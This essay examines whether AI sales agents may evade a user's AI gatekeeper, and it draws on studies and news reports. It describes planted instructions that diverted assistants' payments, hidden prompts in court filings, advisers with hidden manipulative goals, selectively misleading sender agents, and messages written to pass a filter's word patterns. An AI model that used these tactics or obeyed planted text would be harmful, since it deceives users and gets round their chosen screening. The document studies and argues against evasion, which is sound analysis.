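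Planted content can also weaken a refusal that the user has already given. In a test dialogue from *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026), an organisation asked a simulated user for permission to publish a thank-you message on its website. Normally, the user's assistant explained the choice and helped write the refusal. When the organisation had planted content in what the assistant read, the assistant recommended publication. After the user said no, the assistant renewed the organisation's request by suggesting a form of attribution that might meet the user's concern, though it also drafted the refusal.

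A company can mislead an assistant without giving it any instructions. *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), an investigation by Beijing Youth Daily (北京青年报), describes firms that publish invented reviews and expert endorsements where AI assistants are likely to find them. As a result, a smart bracelet that didn't exist appeared in AI recommendations. The assistants weighed the evidence as they normally would, but the evidence was false. By contrast, a company that publishes accurate product descriptions for assistants to read is only trying to persuade them.

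With hidden text, a writer can show a person and a machine different versions of the same document. In August 2026 Techdirt, a technology news site, reported that a plaintiff without a lawyer had hidden instructions for AI tools in court filings, and had hidden more after being caught. A judge could read such a filing without noticing the instructions, while a tool summarising it for the judge would read them.

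Search engines have dealt with a similar problem for years. Google's spam policies forbid cloaking, which means showing users and search engines different content to manipulate rankings and mislead users. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* reports that Google clarified in May 2026 that these policies also cover AI-generated answers in its search engine. The policies allow some differences. A page may include text that only screen readers pick up, and a publisher may put articles behind a paywall if Google can see what a subscriber sees. By the same reasoning, the vendor could include a machine-readable summary for Ana's assistant in its email, as long as the summary matched what Ana would read.

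*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025) compared several kinds of manipulation in one experiment. AI assistants shopped for simulated customers in a market where restaurants and building contractors had their own agents. Some businesses had honest descriptions, for comparison. Others claimed fake credentials, invented customer reviews or made alarming claims about competitors. The most aggressive descriptions contained planted instructions, either a direct order to choose the business or a fake emergency warning against its rivals.

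The experiment dates from October 2025, so its results are a poor guide to what current assistants would do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all the tactics. Planted instructions often diverted every payment made by GPT-4o and two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B. The fake credentials and reviews also won extra payments from the open-weight models.

Bansal and colleagues treat the fake credentials as a psychological tactic and the planted instructions as a technical attack. That distinction matters less for deciding what counts as evasion than the fact that the credentials were fake. A restaurant that really has won an award may mention it, and an assistant that gives weight to the award is responding to evidence. A business that plants an instruction is attempting evasion even if the assistant is hard to fool, as Sonnet 4.5 was.

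### New numbers and repeated requests

*电话那头不是真人 治理如何掐住七寸* (许 and 金, 2026) is an investigation of AI telemarketing published in October 2026 by the Chinese newspaper Zhejiang Daily. Its reporters posed as business customers and contacted more than ten suppliers of AI calling services. One supplier said it regularly replaces its phone numbers to get round blocks by recipients and phone companies. On 11 October, a man in the city of Taizhou blocked a caller that claimed to be recruiting sales agents for a distillery, and it rang him the next day from a different number.

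The new number worked because neither the man nor his phone could identify the caller. Companies do change numbers for ordinary reasons, such as moving office, but one that meant to respect earlier refusals would keep a list of people who had blocked it and not call them from the new number.

The suppliers also made it easy to keep calling. One told 许 and 金 that a single robot could make 3,000 calls a day, compared with 200 to 300 for a human telemarketer. A recipient complained that hanging up makes no difference, because the software doesn't get tired or embarrassed.

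Repetition can defeat an AI gatekeeper even though it doesn't get tired, because language models can respond differently to the same request on different occasions. Suppose Ana's assistant wrongly accepts a pitch 2 percent of the time and judges each attempt independently. The chance that at least one of 50 attempts gets through is then 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent. An assistant that remembered its earlier refusals would be much harder to beat this way. Repetition that relies on the assistant not remembering them therefore fails the disclosure test. If the repetition works by wearing Ana down instead, it counts as pressure.

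Asking again is reasonable if something relevant has changed, for instance if Ana's current invoicing supplier has gone out of business. Rewording the pitch doesn't count, though AI sales agents seem prone to it. In *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* (Nakatsu and Wang, 2026), teams of AI agents pitched research services to a simulated executive at a crypto fund. Agents told only to use mainstream sales tactics repeated the same approach in new words until the software stopped them. They sent 20 messages over five runs and never got a meeting.

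### Writing for the filter

In a harder version of their experiment, when the sales agents got stuck, Nakatsu and Wang's software cleared the agents' record of the conversation and sent a fixed message that the researchers had written to satisfy the gatekeeper's rules. The message won a meeting in all five runs, while agents without this help failed in all five. The rules checked for word patterns, including references to overworked analysts and an offer of extra research capacity, and required that the message not mention a discount.

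Nakatsu and Wang had published the rules themselves, and they present the experiment as a test of whether their software could reach a known solution. For a real sender, the purpose of the word patterns would matter. An executive who set such rules would presumably want to hear from vendors that could relieve overworked analysts. A vendor that offers this service and describes it in the right words is one the executive wants to hear from, but a vendor that uses the same words to sell something else passes the check without offering what the executive wants.

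Personalised emails raise the same problem. Suppose the sales agent mentions that Ana's company has just changed its accounting system, and the message scores better with her spam filter because it looks less like bulk mail. The detail is true and could be useful to Ana, so the filter's operators would have little reason to object. If the agent instead makes random changes to 10,000 copies of a pitch so that the filter won't recognise them as one mailing, Ana gains nothing, and the operators would treat the copies as bulk mail if they knew.

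Google's search policies make a similar distinction when they forbid hiding text "solely to manipulate search engines". "Solely" is a weak standard for a sales agent because the agent could claim that almost any change also helps the reader. A more revealing test is whether the vendor would make the change if the filter didn't exist.

Mass personalisation falls between persuasion and evasion. An agent could write 10,000 emails that are each accurate and relevant but hide that they are part of a bulk mailing. The vendor can avoid this problem by following the rules for bulk senders, including the unsubscribe header, however personal each email is. A vendor that personalises emails so that it can ignore those rules is evading the filter.

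Bansal and colleagues found another weakness that senders could exploit. Every model they tested favoured the first offer it received, choosing it in 60 to 100 percent of cases. A business that replies promptly benefits from this bias, but customers like prompt replies anyway. A business that rushed out an unfinished offer just to be first would be relying on the assistant's failure to compare offers, and an assistant that recognised this would wait for other offers.

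Sender authentication is a simpler case. Even if the vendor sets up SPF and DKIM purely to get more mail past the filter, they only help the filter identify the vendor correctly. They don't give an email any more right to override her assistant's refusal. A vendor could also authenticate its mail and still evade the filter, by registering a new domain whenever the old one's reputation fell. Each domain would pass every check, but the filter could no longer link the vendor to its record, much as the man in Taizhou lost track of his caller.

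### True but selective claims

Ana's assistant turns away suppliers she has never dealt with. Suppose the vendor has just bought a small firm that sold software to Ana five years ago, and its sales agent writes that Ana is a previous customer. That is true in a sense, but the agent has left out the acquisition, which would show the assistant that Ana has never dealt with this vendor.

*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) studies selective claims with a game called MixTalk. A sender agent knows 12 or 24 facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car. It chooses which facts to mention and how to describe them to make a good impression on a screening agent. The screener can verify half of the facts, but each check counts against it and it can make only a few. It then estimates all the facts, including those the sender left out. The sender is penalized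 if a check exposes a lie. The game excludes planted instructions, so the sender has to rely on what it claims and omits.

The researchers then varied how much the screener could verify, using Grok 4.1 Fast as the sender and GPT-5 mini as the screener. When the screener couldn't check anything, the sender invented and exaggerated much more. When the screener automatically learned the truth about every fact the sender mentioned, the sender largely stopped inventing facts and instead left out unfavourable ones. The screener's estimates were still more accurate in this condition than in any other. The comparison involved only one pair of models, but it makes sense that senders would rely mainly on omission, which can look honest, as gatekeepers get better at checking claims.

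Most omissions are not evasion. Sales messages are always selective, and a competent assistant allows for that by asking about what is missing or treating silence as a bad sign. Mahmud and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash, which omitted a great deal, did poorly as a sender, and they attribute this to the suspicion its omissions aroused.

The disclosure test should not require the vendor to reveal every fact that might lead to a refusal. Ana's assistant might well decline the meeting if it knew that a rival's software was cheaper, but nobody expects the vendor to volunteer that. The acquisition is different because the assistant's condition depends on whether Ana has dealt with the vendor, and the agent worded its claim to mislead the assistant about this. If the assistant asks a direct question, the agent may decline to answer and risk a refusal, but it must not give a literally true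 answer that is meant to mislead.

### Writing to Ana's colleague

The sales agent might instead write to Ben, who buys software for Ana's company. Ana's assistant decides who gets Ana's time, not Ben's. If Ben is the right person to evaluate invoicing software, the agent isn't evading the assistant by approaching him, and Ana may well prefer it.

The agent might, however, want Ben only as a way to reach Ana. Her assistant lets colleagues through because she works with them, and a pitch Ben forwards would benefit from that trust. If the agent tells Ben that Ana suggested contacting him, or hides the refusal when it asks him to forward the pitch, it also deceives him. Even an open request to pass the pitch on is a bypass, because Ana never chose Ben to handle appeals. Branwen's call to his great-aunt's daughter was different, since his great-aunt had chosen her daughter to screen her calls.

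If Ben looks at the software, likes it and mentions it to Ana himself, she is hearing a colleague's recommendation, and the vendor has done nothing wrong. Much also depends on what the assistant said. If it said "Ana is not taking meetings with new suppliers", the agent is free to approach Ben about his own work. If it said "We are not considering new suppliers", that may cover Ben too, although the agent could fairly ask whether Ana's assistant has the authority to answer for the whole company.

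## Arguments for and against a duty to accept the refusal

The case for a duty to accept the assistant's refusal can be set out in five steps:

1. Ana may decide who gets her attention.
2. She may exercise that power through a delegate.
3. Her assistant is such a delegate, and this refusal falls within what she authorised.
4. Evading the assistant overrides her decision.
5. So the vendor's sales agent should not evade it.

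The conclusion rules out only evasion, so the agent may still appeal and the vendor may still advertise. Someone could accept the first four steps and still think that a good enough product justifies overriding Ana. To reach the conclusion, the argument needs a reason why her refusal settles the matter.

### Whether Ana may decide who gets her attention

Few would deny that Ana may ignore a salesperson, but it is more controversial to say that the salesperson must leave her alone. Chomanski (2022), in *Mental Integrity in the Attention Economy*, argues for such a duty from a right most people accept, the right against significant interference with their bodies without consent. The usual grounds for that right, such as owning oneself or controlling one's own life, apply equally to the mind. Protecting the mind means protecting attention, because attention is central to perceiving, remembering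 and acting. Ana is therefore free to direct her attention as she likes, and others have a duty not to distract her. She can waive the right, as a basketball player does by agreeing to shoot free throws in front of a hostile crowd. More urgent needs can also override it, so paramedics with sirens don't wrong someone reading in the park.

The vendor can reply that one email takes seconds to delete, and that the right Chomanski describes covers only significant interference. He declines to set a threshold, but says a distraction is probably insignificant if it is brief, rare, harmless or easy to avoid, or if the recipient doesn't much mind it. A first cold email might meet most of these conditions. But after the refusal, the vendor has good reason to think Ana minds, and by evading her assistant it takes away her way of avoiding the message.

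Whether such messages are rare depends on what all the other vendors do. James Williams argues in *Stand Out of Our Light* that people have too long dismissed the harms of competition for their attention as minor annoyances. He thinks these harms together undermine people's capacity to pursue their own goals.

Some accounts of mental rights protect less. *The Right to Mental Autonomy* describes a right to form attitudes in light of reasons, which counts against nudging and against advertising that gives no reasons. Wearing Ana down with repeated requests might violate that right. But an honest pitch that bypasses her assistant and goes to her private address might not violate it, because the pitch gives her reasons. A right over attention better explains what is wrong with the bypass.

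Aas's *In defence of mental integrity* responds to critics who think a right to mental integrity demands too much because people generally have no duty to avoid influencing each other's minds. The vendor could make the same complaint about a right to attention. But the argument about Ana depends only on the claim that a stranger with no call on her time may not force an approach she has refused. People can accept that claim without accepting a general right against distraction or objecting to shop signs and street preachers.

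Senders also have an interest in being heard. *Quiet Enjoyment* (2025) describes how American courts came to recognise "attentional nuisances", which disturb people on their own land without physically harming anything. In public places, protection for attention conflicted with free speech, because speakers may have to attract people's attention to tell them anything, so the Supreme Court looked for a balance. Ana's screened inbox seems closer to her land than to a public street, which is roughly how the courts have treated unwanted mail to the home.

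The vendor's freedom to speak doesn't entitle it to Ana's attention, and it can still publish, advertise and exhibit at trade fairs. A worker who wants to report a danger at a site Ana runs has a stronger claim. As Chomanski notes, a job can create duties of attention, such as a bus driver's duty to watch the road. If Ana's job includes hearing safety complaints, she isn't free to screen them out, but she has no comparable duty to hear sales pitches.

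Buyers also lose something when they turn away unfamiliar sellers, because they miss products they didn't know existed. Most of that loss falls on Ana and her employer, and she can relax her rule if she thinks she is missing too much. But some of it falls on others. The Next Web points out that new companies need ways to reach markets that don't know them. If every buyer shuts out unfamiliar suppliers, established suppliers face less competition, and no single buyer has much reason to care. This gives buyers a reason to set aside some time or a separate channel for newcomers, but it doesn't entitle a newcomer to decide that Ana must make time for it.

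### Whether software can refuse on her behalf

The vendor might say that only people can have authority, so nobody has to accept a program's refusal. Philosophers disagree about what authority is. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. According to Adams, in *In defense of exclusionary reasons*, Raz thinks someone has authority over other people if those people are more likely to do what they have reason to do by obeying than by following their own judgement. Star and Delmas, in *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*, contrast this view with Stephen Darwall's, which ties authority to people's standing to make demands of one another and hold one another to account.

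Neither Darwall's view nor Raz's gives the assistant authority over the vendor. A program can't hold anyone to account in Darwall's sense. The assistant might have authority over Ana in Raz's sense if it chose her meetings better than she does, but the vendor doesn't serve its own goals better by obeying the assistant.

The assistant doesn't need authority of its own, however, because it applies Ana's. A lock has no authority either, but a burglar who picks it still overrides the owner's decision. Unlike a lock, the assistant makes judgements, and some may surprise Ana, but people can adopt a procedure without controlling each result. If a landlord uses a lottery to choose between applicants for a flat, the losers can't dismiss the outcome on the grounds that a lottery isn't a landlord. The landlord must still answer for a badly run lottery, as Ana must for her assistant's mistakes.

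How far a gatekeeper speaks for Ana depends on what she did to appoint or instruct it. Even when it clearly speaks for her, the vendor can object that she never considered this particular offer. But she chose a rule so that she wouldn't have to consider each offer. Moore (2023), in *Requiem for a Concept*, gives one reason for sticking to an earlier decision, which is that deciding again can be more trouble than a slightly better decision would be worth. The vendor's objection is more persuasive for messages she could hardly have had in mind. When she excluded new suppliers, for example, she probably wasn't thinking of one that needed to warn her about a dangerous product.

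### Whether it is enough that she can say no later

The vendor can also argue that evading the refusal doesn't override Ana's decision, since she can still decline the meeting once the pitch reaches her. But she decided not to be asked, which is different from deciding not to buy. By the time she declines, she has spent time on the pitch.

The vendor's reply also assumes that people can reliably say no to a capable AI. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt this. It reports a preregistered experiment, with hypotheses and methods published in advance. The 120 participants each made four simulated decisions after talking to an AI adviser. They chose which of two candidates to hire, which files a coding agent could access, which strategy to pitch to a board and which fund to invest in. In two of the four conversations, the adviser had a hidden goal,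 such as getting the weaker candidate hired. It achieved that goal 65.4 percent of the time.

Some participants also had a "warden", a second, weaker AI model that read the conversation and privately warned them when it detected manipulation. In this group, the adviser with a hidden goal succeeded 30.4 percent of the time. The warden reduced the adviser's success rate by 38 to 45 percentage points in three of the decisions. In the hiring decision, the reduction was 19 points and not statistically significant.

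Everyone in the experiment talked to an AI, so some people might have made the adviser's preferred choice without any steering. They also had reason to think the adviser was there to help them, whereas Ana would know that a sales agent wanted to sell her something. The 65.4 percent is therefore a poor estimate of how often a sales agent would persuade her. But the experiment does cast doubt on whether her ability to say no protects her well enough.

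The warden could only give advice, so the results don't show how well a gatekeeper that blocks messages would work. Blocking a manipulative message prevents it from having any influence, but a gatekeeper may have to judge from a single email, while the warden had a conversation of 9 to 11 turns.

A gatekeeper's mistakes also do more harm than a warden's. The warden reduced the success of honest advisers by an average of 8.6 points, partly because it mistook ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for steering. But participants could still ignore a mistaken warning or look for a compromise. When the warden made them wary of a justified request for file access, they typically offered something narrower, such as uploading a particular file. Ana can't do either when her assistant blocks an honest message, because she never sees it.

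Wachowiak and colleagues also ran simulations with AI models in place of the human participants. Across 14 scenarios, including one in which a sales representative pushed an unnecessary subscription on a charity, wardens cut the success rate of agents with hidden goals from 34.7 to 12.3 percent. They also cut the success rate of honest agents by 14.8 percentage points. The adversary succeeded 13.5 percent of the time when the warden was no more capable than the model it protected, and 10.8 percent when the warden was as capable as the adversary. This suggests that Ana's assistant may not have to match the sales agent's abilities to be useful, although the simulated decisions only imperfectly matched what people did.

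Ana could use a warden instead of a gatekeeper and keep the final say. This would suit someone who worried only about manipulation. But Ana's rule against new suppliers was also meant to save her time, and with a warden she would still spend time on the conversation.

Before this experiment, *Risks from AI persuasion* had already suggested developing AI systems that can tell manipulative content from useful information, so that individuals can filter what they see. It also warns that an assistant that does this filtering might be so reliable on everyday matters that its user lets it choose what news to show, trusts it on questions the user can't check, and becomes locked in to that product. Fear of manipulation by other AIs could also lead people to see only content that agrees with their ideology.

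A duty to respect gatekeepers would give more power to the companies that make them. Ana can limit that power if she can see what her assistant refused, correct its mistakes and switch to another assistant. Allowing senders to evade the assistant would be a worse remedy, because manipulative senders could also claim to be helping her get around a bad filter.

### How a refusal can settle the matter

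Suppose the sales agent accepts that evasion would override Ana's decision, but treats this as a harm to weigh against the benefits. In the earlier example of an accurate spam filter, recipients would have wanted about one in 4,700 of the cold pitches it blocked. If each wanted pitch led to a sale worth $10,000 in profit, getting a blocked pitch through would earn the vendor $2.13 on average. An agent that valued the harm to Ana at one dollar would go ahead. It might hold back at three dollars, but not if the product became twice as profitable. The agent estimates both the harm and the profit, and it works for the vendor, which gains from the sale.

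Raz's idea of an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons, offers an alternative to this weighing. Adams illustrates it with one of Raz's examples, in which Colin promises his wife to decide about their son's education solely on the basis of the boy's interests. The cost of a school and the neighbours' opinion of it would normally matter, but the promise excludes them. Colin doesn't have to show that the boy's interests outweigh the fees, because he has promised not to decide on the basis of fees.

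Ana's refusal can work in the same way. It gives the agent a reason not to write, and it also excludes some of the reasons for writing, such as the vendor's profit, the quality of the software and a prediction that Ana would like it. These considerations may be sound, but they don't count in favour of getting past her assistant, however large the profit.

Raz thought that exclusionary reasons affect which motives a person should act on. Adams objects that people can't choose their motives in this way, and proposes that an exclusionary reason instead stops another reason from counting as a justification. He compares this with American criminal trials, where a court may disregard a confession that police obtained illegally, even if it is reliable. This version suits software better because nobody has to settle what motivates a sales agent before judging whether its message was justified.

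Adams also distinguishes excluding a reason from undercutting it. Adding something rotten to a burger undercuts the reason to eat it, because the burger is no longer tasty. For a vegetarian, the burger may be as tasty as ever, but its taste is excluded as a reason to eat it. Likewise, if Ana's company has no invoices to process, the vendor's software is of no use to her, which undercuts the reason to pitch it. If she has refused to hear from new suppliers, the software may still be very useful to her, but that doesn't justify the vendor in evading her assistant.

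Raz developed the idea largely to explain legal authority, but Heuer (2023), in *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons*, notes that Raz thought such reasons were also common outside the law. As Moore explains, Raz held that promises and legitimate commands exclude other reasons, while requests and threats only add new reasons to weigh. A friend's request for a lift, for example, is a reason to drive, but a busy person may still decline. Moore argues that expert advice is different, since a forecast of rain changes what people should believe about tomorrow's picnic but not what makes a picnic good or bad.

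Ana decides how to spend her time, so her refusal of a meeting is more than a request, though the vendor could argue otherwise. If she asked the vendor to lower its prices, that would be only a request, because the vendor decides those. A sender with better information could reasonably doubt a spam filter that merely predicts what she wants. But her assistant's refusal applies an instruction she gave, so better information about her tastes doesn't cancel it.

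Some philosophers doubt that excluding a reason differs from outweighing it. *The Curious Case of Exclusionary Reasons* argues that clear examples of exclusion are extremely hard to find if the term has a strong meaning, and that any weaker meaning makes exclusion indistinguishable from weight. Surely someone may get past Ana's assistant to tell her that her office is on fire. An objector can say this shows that her refusal is just a heavy reason, which the fire outweighs.

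One reply is that exceptions depend on the kind of reason, not its size. Ana's rule against new suppliers was about sales, however profitable, so it doesn't exclude a warning about a fire. This explains why the vendor's profit can't justify evading the rule, but it is less convincing when Ana would benefit. If the software could save her company from bankruptcy, many people would hesitate to dismiss that benefit entirely. The idea of exclusion doesn't show exactly which considerations, beyond commercial gain, a refusal excludes.

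### The sales agent works for the vendor

One could object that even if all this is right, it need not concern the sales agent, because the vendor pays for the agent and Ana has her own assistant to look after her interests. People who hire a lawyer or a negotiator expect someone on their side, and they would feel betrayed if that person held back out of concern for the opponent. Each side can push hard because the other has a representative too. On this view, Ana needs a better assistant if a sales agent can get past hers.

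The vendor can add that a human salesperson would not give up so easily. A small company whose agent stops at the first automated refusal may lose customers to a larger rival with a persistent sales team. The developer of the underlying model may also have imposed the restraint, though the vendor never asked it to supervise sales ethics. A lawful business that answers to courts and customers might reasonably object to a supplier imposing a duty that the law does not.

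But loyalty to a principal can't justify everything the principal wants. Moore observes that people can create some duties by promising and release others from some duties by consenting, but they can't change most moral duties. Nobody can cancel the duty not to lie or steal, although the person it protects can sometimes consent. The vendor can therefore authorise its agent to spend the vendor's money, lower its prices and argue its case as strongly as honesty allows. It can't authorise the agent to deceive Ana's assistant, because it has no right to do so itself and only Ana could give that permission.

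Lawyers, similarly, may fight hard for a client but may not forge evidence, and few people would call a lawyer disloyal for refusing to. The comparison with negotiators also counts against evasion. A negotiator pushes hard by making a better offer or argument, and the other side can still walk away, whereas a sales agent that evades Ana's assistant interferes with her ability to do so. A human salesperson who tricks a receptionist also does wrong, although one person can do it fewer times a day than an AI agent can.

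This answer shows that the vendor can't escape a duty by hiring an agent, but not that the vendor has the duty in the first place. Almost everyone agrees that lying to the assistant is wrong, but an honest email to Ana's private address is wrong only if her refusal binds strangers, which the vendor may dispute. Whether it does depends on the rest of the argument.

The answer also leaves open how hard the agent should press without evading the refusal, and who should decide when a refusal is ambiguous. It doesn't compensate the vendor for business lost to competitors whose agents evade refusals. If the assistant seems to have made a mistake, the vendor can reasonably expect its agent to appeal. If the agent stops, it should tell the vendor that it has stopped and why, because quietly abandoning Ana as a prospect would let the vendor down and might prevent a legitimate appeal.

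### What happens when every vendor evades

Competition gives vendors a reason to evade buyers' gatekeepers, but it can also leave all the vendors worse off. Suppose two vendors want to sell to the same buyers, and each can either respect the gatekeepers or evade them. The table shows invented profits, with vendor A's listed first.

| | B respects the gatekeepers | B evades them |
|---|---|---|
| **A respects the gatekeepers** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
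| **A evades them** | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B respects the gatekeepers, A earns 5 by evading them and 3 by respecting them. If B evades them, A earns 2 by evading them and 1 by respecting them. A therefore does better by evading whatever B does, so evasion is A's dominant strategy. B faces the same choice, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma in which both evade and earn 2 each, although they could have earned 3 each by respecting the gatekeepers.

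When only one of the two vendors evades, their combined profit stays at 6, but the evader takes 2 from the other. The combined profit falls to 4 only when both evade, possibly because gatekeepers then become stricter with everyone.

Suppose an assistant used by many people accepts a type of message if at least half the messages of that type are wanted. It receives 1,000 messages that appear to answer the recipients' own enquiries, of which 900 are genuine, and it accepts them all. Other senders then disguise 2,000 cold pitches as answers to enquiries, so only 30 percent of the 3,000 messages are genuine. If the assistant can't tell them apart, it rejects them all, and 900 people don't get the answers they asked for.

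The Next Web describes a similar cycle in email sales, in which companies respond to falling reply rates by sending more email, until filters become stricter for everyone. The article argues that the scarce resources are buyers' attention, their trust in email and senders' reputations. It recommends a single limit on how often a company contacts each prospect across all departments, channels and agents. A firm that sells outreach has a reason to recommend such restraint, since it would benefit if its competitors sent less email.

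The two-vendor game leaves out repeated competition. Vendors usually compete more than once, and the threat of losing future profits can discourage evasion. Suppose each vendor respects the gatekeepers until the other evades, after which both evade permanently. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the present value to a vendor of a dollar of profit earned in the next round. Continued respect is worth 3/(1 − δ). Evading now earns 5, then 2 in every later round, which is worth 5 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Respect is at least as profitable if δ is 2/3 or more. But the threat works only if vendors notice each other's evasion, which is difficult when the messages go to other people's inboxes. With hundreds of vendors, it is also hard to know whom to punish.

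Mail providers are in a better position to notice evasion. If a provider catches enough of it to reduce an evader's payoff by more than 2 on average, respecting the gatekeepers becomes the better choice whatever the other vendor does. Gmail's sender reputations help discourage evasion, except by a vendor that keeps changing domains. If both vendors use agents built on the same model, its developer can also train it not to evade gatekeepers. This affects both vendors at once, so neither loses customers to the other.

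The game also leaves out Ana. Two companies that fix prices can face the same payoffs as the vendors, and their customers benefit when one of them breaks the agreement, so we can't conclude from the payoffs alone that vendors ought to cooperate. Evasion differs from price-cutting because it imposes on buyers something they have refused.

In the game, a vendor also has little reason to hold back when everyone else evades, because its restraint costs it money and does little to stop gatekeepers from becoming stricter. The collective argument therefore supports enforcement better than it explains what one vendor owes Ana. Her decision about her own attention gives the vendor a reason to respect her refusal even if its competitors don't.

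### Charging senders for access

Another approach is to make unwanted messages harder to send in bulk, so that less depends on senders' sense of duty. In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (1992), Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that the sender's computer solve a moderately difficult problem, specific to the message and recipient, before sending each message. The recipient's computer can check the answer easily. If each problem takes ten seconds, the delay hardly matters to someone sending a few messages, but it limits one processor to 8,640 messages a day.

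This computing effort is used up without compensating anyone, and it is a poor measure of whether a message is welcome. A clinic sending appointment reminders has to do as much computing per message as the vendor, while a criminal can shift the work to other people's hijacked computers. As computers get faster, the problems have to become harder, which penalises people with old machines.

In *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (2006), Thede Loder, Marshall Van Alstyne and Rick Wash proposed an "attention bond" instead. An unknown sender deposits a sum chosen by the recipient, who reads the message and then decides whether to keep the money or return it. Senders usually have more information about their messages than a filter does, and the bond gives them a reason to use it.

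Suppose people set the bond at one dollar and keep it whenever they don't want the message. If they want 2 percent of the vendor's cold pitches, each pitch costs the vendor 98 cents on average. The Next Web's article reported a reply rate of about one in 220, and at that rate the vendor would lose roughly $216 in bonds per reply. If people want 90 percent of the clinic's messages, each message costs the clinic 10 cents on average. The vendor would have to choose its prospects far more carefully, while the clinic could carry on much as before, especially if patients exempted it from the bond.

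There is also a moral case for paying recipients. The Acton Institute's *Should We Have Property Rights Over Our Attention?* reports the philosopher Thomas Wells's argument that people should have property rights over their attention and that advertisers should pay them rather than third parties. A bond would put something like this into practice for email. It would also let Ana hear from a new supplier confident enough in its product to risk the money, which her present rule prevents.

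Recipients might keep a sender's bond even for messages they were glad to receive, and some might attract messages just to collect bonds. A dollar means more to a job seeker than to a software company, so a flat price favours rich senders. The system also needs a cheap and trustworthy way to hold and transfer the deposits.

A price also changes what a refusal means. In Raz's terms, a refusal gives the vendor a reason to leave its own profit out of the decision, while a price gives it a cost to weigh against that profit, though Ana sets the cost rather than the vendor. If she chooses a price, a vendor that pays it has met her conditions and hasn't evaded her assistant. But if she has simply said no, the vendor can't assume that her attention is for sale and send her a dollar with its pitch. Even with a price, a vendor that can evade her assistant for free has little reason to post a bond,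 so the scheme still needs either a duty not to evade or a gatekeeper that is hard to get past.

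## Existing rules on refusals made through a representative or a signal

A vendor that rejects the moral argument may still have to follow existing rules. Legislators, courts and professional bodies have long told senders how to treat a refusal that comes from a lawyer, a register or software. They rarely had AI assistants in mind, so each rule only partly fits Ana's case.

### Lawyers and debt collectors

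The strictest of these rules binds lawyers. Under Model Rule 4.2 of the American Bar Association (ABA), which state courts adopt with small variations, a lawyer may not discuss a matter with someone they know is represented by another lawyer in that matter, unless the other lawyer consents or the law or a court permits it. The State Bar of Arizona's *ER 4.2 Communication with Person Represented by Counsel* quotes the ABA's comment that the rule prevents overreaching by opposing lawyers, interference in the client-lawyer relationship, and disclosures that clients make without advice.

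Under the comments in North Dakota Courts' *Rule 4.2 Communication with Person Represented by Counsel*, a lawyer may not use someone else to make a forbidden contact. Applied to a refusal from Ana's assistant, this would rule out asking Ben to carry the pitch to Ana. If an organisation has a lawyer, the rule covers only employees who direct or regularly consult the lawyer on the matter, who can commit the organisation, or whose conduct could make it liable. The rule applies only if the lawyer knows about the representation, but a lawyer can't escape it by "closing eyes to the obvious". A vendor that set up its agent to ignore automated replies would be doing much the same.

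The rule applies even if the client starts the conversation. The Missouri Bar's *Can We Talk?* stresses that consent has to come from the client's lawyer. Lawyers may not use their own judgement to set the rule aside. The rule would be too strict for Ana, because if she writes to the vendor herself, the vendor may answer her. The assistant works for her and has no power to overrule her. The rule would also be too lenient, because it lets the parties to a dispute talk to each other directly. It protects a layperson from a trained advocate, but Ana would lose the same half-hour to the vendor's chief executive as to its sales agent.

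A lawyer is also a more dependable representative than an AI assistant. Lawyers hold licences, must keep their clients informed, and risk discipline if they don't. The vendor can look a lawyer up on a register, which it can't do with an assistant. The comparison still supports the idea that a professional can owe deference to a representative whose decision he thinks is wrong, because the person on the other side chose to be represented.

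The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, a federal law from 1977, comes closer to Ana's situation. If a collector knows that a consumer has a lawyer for a debt, and can easily find the lawyer's name and address, the collector must deal with the lawyer instead of the consumer. Unlike a litigant, the consumer can waive this protection by consenting directly to the collector, and the lawyer can consent too. The protection also lapses if the lawyer doesn't respond to the collector within a reasonable period, which the act doesn't define in days.

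This exception applies only when the lawyer fails to respond. A lawyer who writes back to say no has responded, just as Ana's assistant did. The exception exists because the collector has unfinished business with the consumer, which an unresponsive lawyer could otherwise hold up forever. That reason doesn't extend to a cold pitch, since the vendor has no business with Ana until she agrees to some. The act covers only personal, family and household debts, so it doesn't apply to a collector chasing Ana's employer for an unpaid invoice.

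### From the mailbox to the do-not-call register

In *Rowan v. United States Post Office Department* (1970), the Supreme Court considered a law that let householders stop mail from a particular sender. A person who received an advertisement he found sexually provocative could ask the Post Office to order the sender to stop writing to him and take him off its mailing lists. Mailers argued that this violated their freedom of speech.

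The Court upheld the law. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that a mailer's right to communicate "must stop at the mailbox of an unreceptive addressee". Nobody could review the householder's opinion of the advertisement, so in principle he could use the law against a dry-goods catalogue. The Court saw this as a strength, because otherwise an official would have to judge what people should receive. The order also covered all later mail from the sender to that householder, however different from the first advertisement. The Postal Service still runs the procedure.

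*Rowan* supports the claim that Ana need not justify her refusal, but the householder in that case refused the mail himself, by filling in a form. The closest thing to a gatekeeper was a provision that let parents add their children under 19 to the order. Justice William Brennan, concurring, worried that parents could use it to keep political or religious mail from an 18-year-old. His concern shows that a power to refuse for oneself is harder to defend when someone uses it for another person who might disagree.

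Do-not-call registers let people refuse a whole class of callers at once. The American register opened in 2003, and a federal appeals court upheld it the following year, relying on *Rowan*. Telemarketers must check their lists against it at least every 31 days, and registrations don't expire. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) did not let private companies sign people up when the register opened, which avoided the kind of dispute over defaults that later hurt Do Not Track. A company may still call people for 18 months after they buy from it and for three months after they make an enquiry, but it must stop sooner if they tell it to.

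The register protects residential subscribers. The FTC's telemarketing rule exempts most calls to businesses, although since 2024 it has forbidden misrepresentations in them. A salesperson who calls Ana's desk phone about invoicing software therefore breaks no federal do-not-call rule, even after her assistant has declined. A call to a mobile phone she uses for both work and personal calls is harder to classify. Britain, by contrast, has a second register, the Corporate Telephone Preference Service, where companies can list their numbers.

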